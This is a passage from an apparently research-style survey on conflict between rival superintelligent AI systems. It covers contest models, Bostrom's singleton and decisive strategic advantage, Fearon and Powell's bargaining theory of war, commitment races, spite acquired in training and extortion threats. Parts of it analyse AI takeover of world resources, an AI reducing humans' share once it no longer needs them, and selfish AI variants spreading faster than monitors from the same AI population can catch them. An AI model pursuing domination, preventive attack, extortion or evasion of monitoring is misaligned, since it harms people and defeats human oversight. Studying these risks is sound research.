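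The formula is open to question. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that success can depend on either the ratio of the two efforts or the difference between them. Forces of 102 and 101 are almost equal as a ratio, but a function based on the difference gives them the same odds as forces of 2 and 1.

*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) uses the difference form to study players who build up power over many periods. The distribution of power approaches one of three stable patterns: equal sharing among everyone, equal sharing among a few, or control by one player. Extra power is worth most to a player closely matched with its opponents, so players who fall behind invest less and fall further behind. In a small group, competition can keep the players equal, but Papazyan proves that in a large enough group power must end up with a few. Two rivals are therefore more likely than two hundred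 to reach a lasting division. However, the model's players live for one period and pass their power on to successors, and Papazyan notes that the results change if players are very patient, as a superintelligence might well be.

### What changes when the rivals are AI systems

Copying lets an AI turn captured resources into fighting power quickly. A country that conquers a province may wait years before the province adds anything to its army, but if B captures a data centre, it can run more copies of itself there the same day. This shortens each round of the contest without changing m, so the five rounds in which a lead of 1.1 to 1 grew to 21 to 1 might take a week instead of five years. Mines and factories would slow the contest, because B cannot copy them.

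Speed matters mostly because it reduces the resources each move takes. An AI that finds a flaw in minutes can make many more attempts with the same resources than one that needs a week. In the FlipIt equilibrium, halving the resources A needs per move also halves the time B holds the data centre, as long as A's moves already took fewer resources than B's.

Returns to scale could raise or lower m. A single unknown flaw in widely used software may give access to every machine that runs it, so a side with slightly better researchers could capture many machines at once. Diversity has the opposite effect, because if B's domain consists of many different systems, some not connected to any network, A has to capture each one separately. Large domains are also harder to run, and an optimiser would gain less from each conquest if its delegates came into conflict, as copies of one model already have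 in tests.

Self-improvement affects how large the lead is to begin with. Suppose A and B each double their ability every year and B starts half a year later. A then stays about 1.4 times as capable as B indefinitely. But if doubling takes less time as systems become more capable, the same half-year lead makes that ratio grow. In a simple model, the growth rate is proportional to the square of ability. Ability is then proportional to 1/t, where t is the time left until the formula reaches infinity, which no real system would do. A is 1.5 times as capable as B when A has a year left, and six times as capable when it has a tenth of a year left. Nobody knows whether AI research will follow either formula, and B could narrow the gap by copying A's ideas or stealing its software.

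A single winner need not emerge even when attack costs less than defence. Suppose A and B own one data centre each and play FlipIt over both. If a move costs the owner 1 and the attacker 2, each side holds its own data centre 75 per cent of the time and nets 0.5 from it, while its attacks on the other net nothing. If the costs are reversed, each side holds the other's data centre 75 per cent of the time. Each still nets 0.5, and neither drives the other out. But the whole 0.5 now comes from attacking, and a side that built another data centre would net nothing from it. The result may therefore be something like Hirshleifer's amorphy, in which nobody builds much because nobody can keep what they build.

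It is hard to predict whether AI will favour the attacker or the owner of a system. Skill at finding flaws helps an attacker, but it also helps an owner who can repair the flaws first. The answer may differ between software, which an owner can restore from a clean copy, and a power station, which an attacker can wreck.

### The case for a single dominant agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with only one effective decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be an AI or a world government, and a singleton could come about by agreement or by conquest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might well be in a position to form one.

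Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the time an AI project takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to make it at the same time. The leader could then gain what he calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, an advantage large enough for complete world domination. If the transition takes decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

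Bostrom also thought that an AI would be more likely than a human government to use such an advantage. Governments hold back because they are unsure of success, their leaders may gain little from still more power, and their own officials and soldiers may not cooperate. An AI that could always use more resources to pursue its goal, and whose copies share that goal, would have fewer reasons for restraint.

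A large enough head start could defeat B even where contests are not very decisive. Suppose A begins with a lead of 1,000 to 1 and m is only 0.5. The lead would eventually disappear, but after the first year it is still about 32 to 1. B then has only three of the 100 mines, which is too few if it needs five to survive.

It is hard to tell how far ahead the leading developer is, because release dates are a poor guide to what each company has in its laboratories. Even a ten-day lead would be enough for Bostrom's argument if the transition were fast enough. Under the square formula, that lead would make A twice as capable as B when A had ten days left.

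A single winner could also emerge slowly. Levine and Modica (2012) set out assumptions under which the strongest of several societies in conflict wins in the long run, and examine the limits of those assumptions. Such results would apply to AI systems only if the strongest system stayed strongest for long enough. If the lead changes often, the contest could continue indefinitely.

### The case for lasting plurality

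More than one optimiser could survive if the stronger side would gain little from conquest. B might be able to destroy its own mines before A captured them, so A would spend resources on a war without gaining working mines. This protects B only if A believes B would do it. A's goal might also have a limit, so that it has no use for B's mines once it has built its telescopes. Weaker rivals might also combine against the strongest. However, a side that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can, so an expected shift in power can be dangerous even if neither side is ahead yet.

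A broader argument for plurality comes from ecology. Its supporters claim that powerful agents with conflicting goals seldom exterminate one another and usually settle into avoidance, indifference or mutualism, in which each benefits the other. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People and jellyfish can harm each other, but people generally find it easier to swim somewhere else than to get rid of the jellyfish. Companies and criminal gangs likewise tend to look for new markets before they try to destroy a competitor, partly because desperate opponents fight back hard. Supporters add that greater ability makes cooperation, avoidance and destruction all easier, so they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to be more destructive.

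The examples are real, but they don't show that such outcomes would be usual between rival superintelligences. Most pairs of species do not compete for the same things, so their indifference to each other is weak evidence about two optimisers that both want all the steel. Biologists today also can't observe many of the relationships that ended when one side eliminated the other. Greater ability may make every option easier without making every option equally attractive. An optimiser that can use any amount of steel gains more by capturing a mine than by avoiding its owner, so it will capture the mine once doing so is easy enough.

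It is more plausible that rivals will avoid conflict while there is unclaimed material. If A can open a new mine using fewer resources than it would need to take one from B, expansion is the better choice. This could remain true for a very long time if the rivals can reach other planets, although they might still fight over who gets to a particular planet first.

### Mutualism between unequal parties

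Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that mutual benefit will not last when one party is far more capable than the other. Most of the paper's results concern humans and AI, not rival AI systems. In its model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI produces at its full rate only if humans receive enough to keep working, and otherwise at a fraction θ of that rate. θ ranges from 0, where the AI depends completely on people, to 1, where it does not need them.

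An AI that does not care about people will give them at most a share of 1 − θ, because that is the share of its output it would lose without their help. Suppose humans need 20 per cent of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this is also enough to keep them working. Trade can then keep them at that level only while the AI would lose more than 20 per cent of its output without them. The AI's capability does not affect this condition, because greater capability raises its output with and without human help in the same proportion.

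People may do badly even while the AI still needs them. A bargain guarantees them only what they would get if talks failed (their disagreement point), which may be worse than their situation before AI if they would then lose land or energy. They have some additional protection if they can impose losses on the AI. If γ is this loss as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, people can keep their old standard of living only if the share they need is less than 1 − θ + γ. Mohseni assumes but does not prove that θ rises and γ falls as AI becomes more capable.

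Biology provides some support for this. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, have lasted because their hosts need them. One microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way of doing its essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Mohseni accepts the common objection that an AI with no need of people would also have no reason to harm them, but only for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have, which an AI with insatiable goals could not do.

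Much of the same reasoning would apply to A and B if one were far stronger than the other. In the industrial network, A has a reason to pay for B's schedules only while it needs them. If A built a spare data centre as good as B's, only B's ability to do damage would stop A from cutting B's share to nothing. But two superintelligences might be close in ability, each able to inflict heavy losses on the other. In that case, Mohseni's argument gives no reason to think a division between them would fail.

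One of Mohseni's results concerns competition among variants of an AI that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves 20 per cent of its resources to humans grows more slowly than a selfish one that keeps everything, unless monitors penalise the selfish variant by more than 20 per cent on average. If monitors catch the selfish variant half the time and remove 60 per cent of its resources, the average penalty is 30 per cent and the variant dies out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch a smaller share of offenders as the selfish variant spreads. In this example, it takes over once it makes up more than a third of the population. A similar process could undermine a division between A and B that both leaders wanted to keep, if delegates that raided the other side's mines grew faster than those that respected the border.

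## Why rational rivals might still fight

The models in the previous section left out agreements. If A and B can talk, they seem to have no reason to fight, because they could share whatever a war would destroy. Political scientists have long asked why states fight anyway. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series of essays on conflict between advanced AI systems, builds on their answers. The theory consists of proofs about idealised parties, supported by historical cases. Whether it applies to superintelligences is a matter of argument.

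### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B could fight over a year's output of the network, and the winner would take all 100 units. A would win with probability 0.6, but fighting would lose A 10 units and B 15, whoever wins. A then expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Both therefore prefer any agreement that gives A between 50 and 75 units and B the rest. These agreements form the *bargaining range*. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this range to state the puzzle exactly. If A wins with probability p, and the two sides lose c_A and c_B by fighting, as fractions of the stake, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is c_A + c_B, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement.

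The common explanation that one side expected to gain from a war is incomplete, because both sides may do better with a deal. Suppose A now receives only 40 units and would gain 10 on average by fighting. B would do better to offer A 55 units and keep 45 than to fight and expect 25. The absence of a higher authority also explains little by itself, since it permits war without making it worthwhile. Fearon argued that a real explanation has to show why the parties cannot find an agreement in the range, or cannot keep one.

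His proof that the range exists assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. It also assumes that they can divide the stake finely and that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff.

### Private information

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A can make a single demand, which B must accept or fight. A expects 50 units from war. War would cost B either 15 units or 5, and only B knows which. B would settle for 25 units if the cost is 15, but would hold out for 35 if it is 5. A can therefore demand 65 units, which B will accept in either case, or 75, which B will accept only if war would cost it 15. If q is the probability of the higher cost, demanding 75 gives A an expected 75q + 50(1 − q), which is more than 65 when q is above 0.6. If q is 0.8, A expects 70 units from the larger demand,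 so making it is rational despite a one in five chance of war.

A could ask B how much a war would harm it. But B would say 5 whether the true figure was 5 or 15, because that answer would lower A's demand, so A would learn nothing. Fearon proved that in a model of this kind, if messages don't themselves affect either side's payoff and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says. B would be more convincing if it did something it would avoid were the figure 15, such as moving its forces in a way that raises the risk of war.

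The parties may also disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of victory at 80 per cent and B puts A's chance at 40 per cent, A wants at least 70 units and B at least 45, which adds up to more than 100. Under a strict definition of rationality, two parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so they could restore the bargaining range by sharing what they know. But sharing information can destroy the advantage it gives. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan and refused to compromise with it. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan could not have explained how it planned to win without making victory less likely. A would be in the same position if it knew of a flaw in B's software, because B would repair the flaw as soon as A proved that it existed.

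The philosopher Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the strength of AI systems is unusually hard to judge. Test scores do not show how likely a system is to win, researchers cannot read its plans from its inner workings, and there are no earlier wars to learn from. His argument is about war between AI and people. A and B would also lack precedents, but they might be better than people at analysing each other and more likely to draw the same conclusions from the same data.

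Secrecy can also break down by itself when parties are able to prove their strength, as Clifton describes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* The strongest parties do so because it gets them better terms. Silence then suggests that a party is not among the strongest, so the next strongest have a reason to prove their strength too, and so on. This stops if a party cannot prove its strength without revealing the secret behind it. That party might reveal the secret only if its rival first makes a binding promise not to exploit it, perhaps one that the two secure by inspecting each other's code.

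Even a correct account of the incentives would not predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, only someone with B's private information could have predicted whether A's demand would lead to war.

Private information is also a poor explanation of long wars, because fighting reveals it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 39 of the 123 civil wars begun between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years, by which time each side usually knew the other well. Better information can even make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to satisfy him. Superintelligences would presumably learn about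 each other much faster than armies do, so a long war between them would probably have some other cause.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Two parties that know everything about each other may still fight if neither can make a *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe. In the simplest case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, A and B would both gain from a binding promise not to raid. Another case is the *preventive attack*, in which one side fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

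Suppose the network will yield 100 units this year and 100 next year. The winner of a war at the start of this year would get the output of both years, while the winner of a war next year would get only that year's. Each side would lose 10 units in either war. A's chance of winning is 80 per cent now but will be 20 per cent next year, because B is improving faster.

If A fights now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units, and B expects 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. If they keep the peace, B can give A at most 100 units this year. Next year, B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 units from fighting, so it will leave A at most 30. Peace therefore gives A at most 130 units over the two years. A attacks, although both sides would prefer a binding agreement that gave A 160 units and B 40. B would promise A 60 units next year, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise.

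Powell derived a general condition for this kind of failure. The *bargaining surplus* is what remains after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting, here 200 − 150 − 30 = 20 units. Peace breaks down whenever waiting raises the amount one side can secure by fighting by more than this surplus. In this case, waiting a year raises B's amount from 30 to 70, a gain of 40. A smaller shift in power would leave room for peace, since A would not need to attack if its chance of winning next year were above 40 per cent. A more destructive war would also leave room for peace. If each side lost 30 units in either war, A would expect only 130 from fighting now, while peace could give it up to 150.

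An optimiser that is becoming weaker than its rival may fight even if it does not expect the rival to attack later. Fearon observed that a declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. His main example is Germany before the First World War, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nobody could have held it to that promise later.

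Goldstein thinks that AI will make such shifts in power larger and faster, because more data and computing power improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. He is discussing AI overtaking people, however. Two AI systems, A and B, could both improve very quickly without giving either a reason to attack, because only their relative strength matters. The danger is greatest if self-improvement magnifies small leads, since the side that is behind would then have a reason to attack early if it still had a reasonable chance of winning.

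The rising side can sometimes prevent the attack by giving up part of its strength. If B handed over enough machines to keep A's chance of winning next year at 50 per cent, peace could give A up to 160 units. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation in this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. But B's main strength might be its own design, and it is much harder to hand over part of a design or to prove that one has stopped improving it.

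### First strikes, concessions and the cost of defence

A first-strike advantage can make every peaceful division unstable. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first, but only 0.4 if B does. If A again loses 10 units by fighting and B loses 15, A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 70 of the 100 units, and B only if it gets at least 45. No division satisfies both. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeating the game does not help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a side that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first.

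Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that such advantages make other problems worse by narrowing the range of stable agreements. First-strike advantages might matter more in software conflicts, where an attacker could exploit one undiscovered flaw to disable much of a rival's domain in minutes.

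Some concessions strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Fearon and Powell found that the parties can avoid this problem if strength changes smoothly with each concession, because they can then adjust the terms in small steps. Sudden jumps in strength are more dangerous. A could hand over its mines one at a time, but handing over the only data centre might turn an even contest into a hopeless one. Goldstein gives examples of terms between AI and people that would change who could win a later war, such as permission for an AI to improve itself and a switch that lets people turn it off.

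Rivals can also have reason to fight because keeping the peace uses up resources. Suppose A and B each receive 50 units a year and spend 15 of them on defence, leaving 35 for telescopes or ships. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the network, but the winner would get the remaining 80 units a year and no longer need defences. With an even chance of winning, each side expects 40 units a year from war, so both prefer it if they care enough about the future. An agreement to disarm would give them 50 each, but neither could trust the other to keep it. Powell finds signs of such reasoning in a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. The endless secret contest over a data centre, described in the previous section, could create the same temptation.

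### Indivisible stakes

Some things lose their value when divided. Suppose A and B both want sole control of the network's only launch site, which is worth 100 units to each, and the odds and losses from war are the same as in the first example. B would rather fight than give up the site, because fighting gives it an expected 25 units and giving up gives it nothing. A would also rather fight than give up the site, so there seems to be no agreement that both prefer to war.

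Fearon accepted indivisibility as a possible cause of war but thought it rare, since the side that gets the site can usually compensate the other with something else. Powell went further and argued that there is always an agreement both sides prefer to war. For example, A and B could hold a lottery that gives A the site with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, whereas war is worth 50 and 25. But the loser may fight anyway once it knows the result, so Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem.

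Clifton's treatment is less consistent. His full list of causes includes indivisible stakes when the parties cannot randomise, but a footnote claims that a rational war over such a stake is not inefficient for them. This seems wrong under his own definition of costly conflict, which requires only that some other outcome would have been better for everyone. If A wins the site in a war, both sides would have been better off if B had handed it over at the start. The lottery is useful because B could not have known in advance that A would win.

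### Miscoordination

Fearon assumed that rational parties reach an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. Clifton does not assume this, because a party can maximise expected utility and still be wrong about what the other will do. In the game of Chicken discussed earlier, two players can collide even though neither makes a reasoning error. Rational parties can likewise end up fighting even when the bargaining range is wide and both know exactly where it lies.

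Suppose A can demand 60 or 70 units while B can demand 30 or 40, and they must choose at the same time. Each side gets what it demanded if the demands total 100 or less. Otherwise they fight, in which case A expects 50 units and B expects 25. A does better to demand 70 if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to demand 30. B does better to demand 40 if it thinks A is more than a third likely to demand 60. If each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to make the smaller demand, both make the larger one and they fight. Demands that the parties committed to in advance can clash in the same way, and Clifton considers this the central example of catastrophic miscoordination.

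Failing to coordinate can also make a war worse once it has begun. In Goldstein's example, both sides get a payoff of 0.4 if they limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States have often settled on obvious limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, without any formal agreement. Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would have few such limits in common, because an AI might have no cities or civilians. Two AI systems could have more in common, particularly if both had learned from the same human writing.

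### Whether the list is complete

Clifton claims that, apart from a few implausible cases, these are the only reasons parties that maximise expected utility would fight. His informal argument starts from a theorem by Kalai and colleagues (2010). If all parties have complete information, can make promises that depend on one another's promises, and can randomise together, then every efficient outcome that gives each party more than it could guarantee itself can be reached in some equilibrium. A game with no efficient equilibrium must therefore lack at least one of these conditions, which means that the parties have private information, cannot commit, or are fighting over an indivisible stake and cannot settle it by lottery.

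Even if an efficient equilibrium exists, the parties may not reach it. They may settle on a worse equilibrium, such as total war in Goldstein's example, or misjudge each other and reach none. Clifton adds a strange possibility in which a party refuses to cooperate because it fears that its rival punishes those who offer conditional cooperation but spares those who simply refuse.

The argument is persuasive, partly because its categories are so broad. Miscoordination covers almost any case in which rational parties hold wrong beliefs about each other's choices. The burden of defence is not on Clifton's list, but it fits under inability to commit, because the two sides would disarm if they could trust each other. An exhaustive list does not show how often each cause would operate.

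Two gaps matter more for AI. First, the list treats each party as a single agent, but Powell describes a ruling faction that takes its country to war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power. An optimiser with many delegates could have a similar problem. If the delegate in charge of A's defences controls 5 units of output in peace and expects to control 15 in war, it has a reason to provoke B even though war would leave A worse off. The list covers this case only if the delegate is counted as a separate party.

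The other gap is limited reasoning. Fearon noted that analysts with identical information can reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, and he set such cases aside as imperfect rationality. But no physical system can work out every consequence of what it knows, so two superintelligences could disagree about who would win even after sharing all their data, though perhaps by much less than people would.

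### Whether superintelligences could avoid these problems

Optimists have argued the opposite: "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war". On this view, the two sides would agree on the likely result of a war and divide their resources accordingly. If they could not agree, they could simulate the war, or fight over one per cent of what they own, and bind themselves to accept the result. If one side had a secret advantage, the other could promise it a larger share for proving that the advantage was real.

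The claim that sufficiently rational agents would not fight depends heavily on what "sufficiently rational" means. In the example of preventive attack, A and B predicted everything correctly, and A still attacked because B could not bind itself. Some optimists reply that sufficiently rational agents could bind themselves. That makes the claim nearly true by definition and leaves open whether a real superintelligence would have this ability. The offer to check A's secret is also weak because B will start looking for the secret as soon as A mentions it.

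Clifton accepts that AI systems may be much better than states at making promises and proving facts. For example, they might let rivals inspect copies of themselves, or merge into a single successor that carries out a treaty. He gives three reasons why they might fight anyway.

One reason rational rivals might still fight is competitive pressure early in the development of advanced AI. Becoming transparent may take time and resources that a system could have spent keeping up with its rivals. If A spent three months redesigning itself so that B could verify its promises, and B spent those months getting stronger, A might end up unable to defend itself. Both could then put off the redesign, even though each would welcome it if the other did the same.

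AI systems might also be able to start destructive conflicts well before they gain abilities that could help prevent them, such as designing trustworthy successors, examining a rival's workings, or foreseeing where their own reasoning will lead. Today's systems offer weak evidence for this, since OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face while AI agents still struggled to deal with one another as peers. But this gap may only reflect developers' priorities, since they have put great effort into coding skill, which helps in attacks, and may have put less into cooperation between agents.

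The remaining reason is that computation has limits. A very complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. The rival might also have no way to check that the civilisation had revealed its real private information. Unlike the other two reasons, this one would still apply to mature superintelligences.

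Rivals can still avoid war when their forecasts are imperfect. In the first example, the bargaining range is 25 units wide, so an agreement remains possible even if each side overestimates its own chance of winning by 12 percentage points. Limits on computation are therefore most dangerous when a war would destroy little compared with what is at stake. Early pressure and missing abilities could do more damage, even if they last only briefly, because a war in that period might decide who controls everything afterwards.

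### Conflict that a party does not mind

So far, A and B have both disliked fighting, but Clifton also considers *conflict-prone preferences*, which make a party dislike it less. In the extreme case, a party might prefer war to every settlement its rival could accept, and the war would then not count as costly conflict. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder ones still narrow the bargaining range, which makes all the other causes of war more dangerous.

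*Spite* is a preference for harm to someone else. Suppose A's utility is its own number of units minus half of B's. In the first example, fighting leaves A with an expected 50 units and B with 25, an outcome worth 50 − 12.5 = 37.5 to A. A share of x units is worth x − 0.5(100 − x), so A insists on at least 58.3 units, up from 50 without spite. If B is equally spiteful, it will let A have at most 66.7, and the range of shares both would accept shrinks from 25 units to about 8. If each dislikes the other's gains as much as it likes its own, the range disappears.

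An appetite for risk has a similar effect. Suppose A's utility is the square of its share divided by 100, so that half the output is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. If the costs of war are still 10 and 15 on this scale, A will accept no less than 70.7 units. If B has the same utility function, it will accept no less than 50, so no division satisfies both. Powell's lottery still works here, because a peaceful gamble with the same odds gives both sides the risk they like without the destruction, though they would have to trust each other to honour the result.

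An *unforgiving* party would rather punish its rival forever than accept any terms but its preferred ones. Two such parties with different preferred terms behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to. Clifton cites a model by Abreu and Sethi (2003) in which a minority with such preferences can persist in a population when more rational bargaining has disadvantages of its own.

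AI systems might acquire spiteful preferences in training. Suppose an agent can give up 5 points to destroy 15 of an opponent's. If training rewards the agent's own score, doing this lowers its reward by 5. But if training rewards the difference between its score and its opponents' average, its reward rises by 10 when there is only one opponent. With four opponents, their average falls by only 3.75, so the agent's reward falls by 1.25. Contests between pairs of agents therefore encourage spite more than contests in large groups. Biologists have used comparable arguments to explain how spite could evolve in animals, and Clifton suggests that similar pressures could appear in AI training.

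An agent trained in this way might value harm for its own sake, or it might have learned only that harming opponents raises its score in that kind of contest. As with the network trained on red doors, the two possibilities would look the same in training but could lead to very different behaviour between superintelligences. Spite might also come from human data. People in negotiations often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and an AI that learned from their behaviour could mistake this error for a wish to see the other side lose.

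Clifton recommends finding and removing the training environments that reward such preferences, as long as this does not make the agents less competitive. That condition could be hard to meet, because contests with a single winner are also a good way to teach an agent strategy.

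## Commitments, threats and ways to make them less destructive

In the previous section's example of preventive attack, A attacked because nothing would stop B from breaking its promise to give A 60 units the following year. If B could alter its own code so that it had to keep the promise, and A could inspect the change, A would have no reason to attack. But B could use the same ability to rule out ever accepting less than 70 of the 100 units. If A had already ruled out accepting less than 40, the two would fight, even though both might have preferred many other agreements to fighting.

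People find it hard to bind themselves so firmly. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents had little to fear, but an AI might be able to rewrite itself so that it would carry out such a threat. DiGiovanni (2026) suggests in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that it could also hand the decision to a subagent whose instructions its rivals can audit. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

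### Promises, demands, threats and extortion

A *promise* commits a party to do something that another party wants, such as handing over 60 units next year. A *demand* states the least that a party will accept. If the other side refuses, both get the disagreement point. A *threat* commits a party to harm another unless it complies, even though carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off too. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit contrasted threats with *warnings*, which announce something that would be worse for the other party but not for the speaker. If A tells B that it will open its own steelworks unless B lowers its prices, and the steelworks would pay for itself, A has given a warning.

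*Extortion* is threatening harm that one would otherwise have no interest in doing, in order to get something from the target. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. Some threats are purely defensive. If A threatens to retaliate when B raids A's mines, A is asking B only to leave things as they are.

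It is harder to distinguish extortion from trade. Suppose B refuses to schedule A's factories unless A pays. This is trade if B would not have done the work for free, and extortion if B would have done so and is refusing only to put pressure on A. Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing what B would have done if it had no hope of payment.

Suppose B threatens to wreck one of A's telescopes unless A hands over 10 units. If B wrecks it, A loses 20 units and B loses 5. Once A has refused, B gains nothing by going ahead, so A will believe the threat only if B has bound itself to carry it out. If A gives in with probability c, B expects 10c − 5(1 − c) units from making the threat, which is positive when c is more than a third. B will not make the threat if it knows A will never give in. But if B wrongly thinks A is likely to give in, it may bind itself to the threat, and then both lose.

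### A demand game

Demands can clash even if nobody threatens anything, as in the previous section's example of miscoordination. In a simpler version, A and B must each demand either 40 or 60 of the 100 units. If the demands total 100 or less, each gets what it demanded and any remainder goes unused. If both demand 60, they fight and end up with 10 each.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
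| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B demanding 40. A is sure of 40 units if it demands 40, and expects 60p + 10(1 − p) if it demands 60, so demanding 60 is better when p is above 0.6. If p is 0.7, A expects 45 units from demanding 60, so it demands 60. If B also thinks A is 70 per cent likely to demand 40, both demand 60 and each gets 10.

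As in Chicken, either side would benefit from being the first to commit visibly to the larger demand. The danger, which DiGiovanni describes with the same figure, is that both AIs may lock in a demand for 60 per cent before either can verify the other's.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo argued that such delays could push rivals into committing as early as possible. His argument concerns *consequentialists*, by which he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their present options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up, even malicious ones. They give in to credible threats unless they care enough about avoiding a reputation for giving in, which may invite more threats.

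If both descriptions fit, the agent that commits first has a large advantage. An agent commits "first" if the other takes its commitment into account when deciding, regardless of which acted earlier in time. If A studies B before deciding and learns that B will demand 60 units, A's best choice is to demand 40. A might have done better to commit without studying B. Information about a rival is usually useful, but here it can weaken an agent's position.

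Finally, the argument holds that an agent in a hurry commits before it has thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to demands that exceed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

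The two solutions often agree, but not always. Suppose A and B get nothing if they fail to agree, and B can use at most 40 of the 100 units. The Nash solution gives A 60 and B 40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for A and 40 for B, so A gets about 71 and B about 29. If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B on its Nash share, their demands add up to about 111 units. Both solutions have respectable mathematical justifications, so each AI can believe its demand is fair.

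One objection is that a superintelligence would foresee the bad outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that AIs face pressure to commit early, before they are wise enough to do this. Each AI weighs the advantage of committing against the value of thinking longer, but the race makes it stop thinking sooner than would be best for everyone.

Another objection is that threats and fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answered that an AI can make a lasting commitment by changing its code, that others may find such commitments easier to believe, and that some AIs may be too strong for their victims to punish. Reputation might also restrain AIs less than it restrains people, particularly if they do not expect to meet many other powerful agents. People do threaten and fight each other under anarchy. Kokotajlo held these claims tentatively and did not argue that disastrous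 commitments were the most likely outcome. But his argument assumes that AIs will be consequentialists in his narrow sense, and most of the replies attack this assumption.

### Ways to resist a rival that commits first

A commitment has no effect on a rival that does not know about it, so the competition can shift from committing first to avoiding learning what the other has done. In Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded and cannot see it. But if both drivers wear blindfolds, each has to guess what the other will do, and they may crash. One commenter suggested adding a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner still loses to one with only a blindfold, because only the driver with the scanner can react.

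A *conditional commitment*, which depends on what the other side has committed to, looks more promising. In the demand game, A could use a flexible program that demands 60 unless B's program always demands 60, in which case it demands 40. This avoids a clash with a stubborn rival and takes advantage of a modest one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows why it may not help. The paper's example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting, but the same problem can arise in the demand game. Suppose A thinks B is 70 per cent likely to use the flexible program and 30 per cent likely to be stubborn. Always demanding 60 then gives A an expected 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 units, more than the 40 it would get by always demanding 40. The flexible program would give it only 19, since two flexible programs both demand 60. If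 B has similar beliefs, both always demand 60 and each gets 10.

An agent can also refuse to give in to any threat. Parfit considered a world in which everyone can see everyone else's dispositions. There, an agent benefits from becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, because others then give in. The defence is to become a "threat-ignorer", who never gives in, because a threat-fulfiller who knows this will not threaten them.

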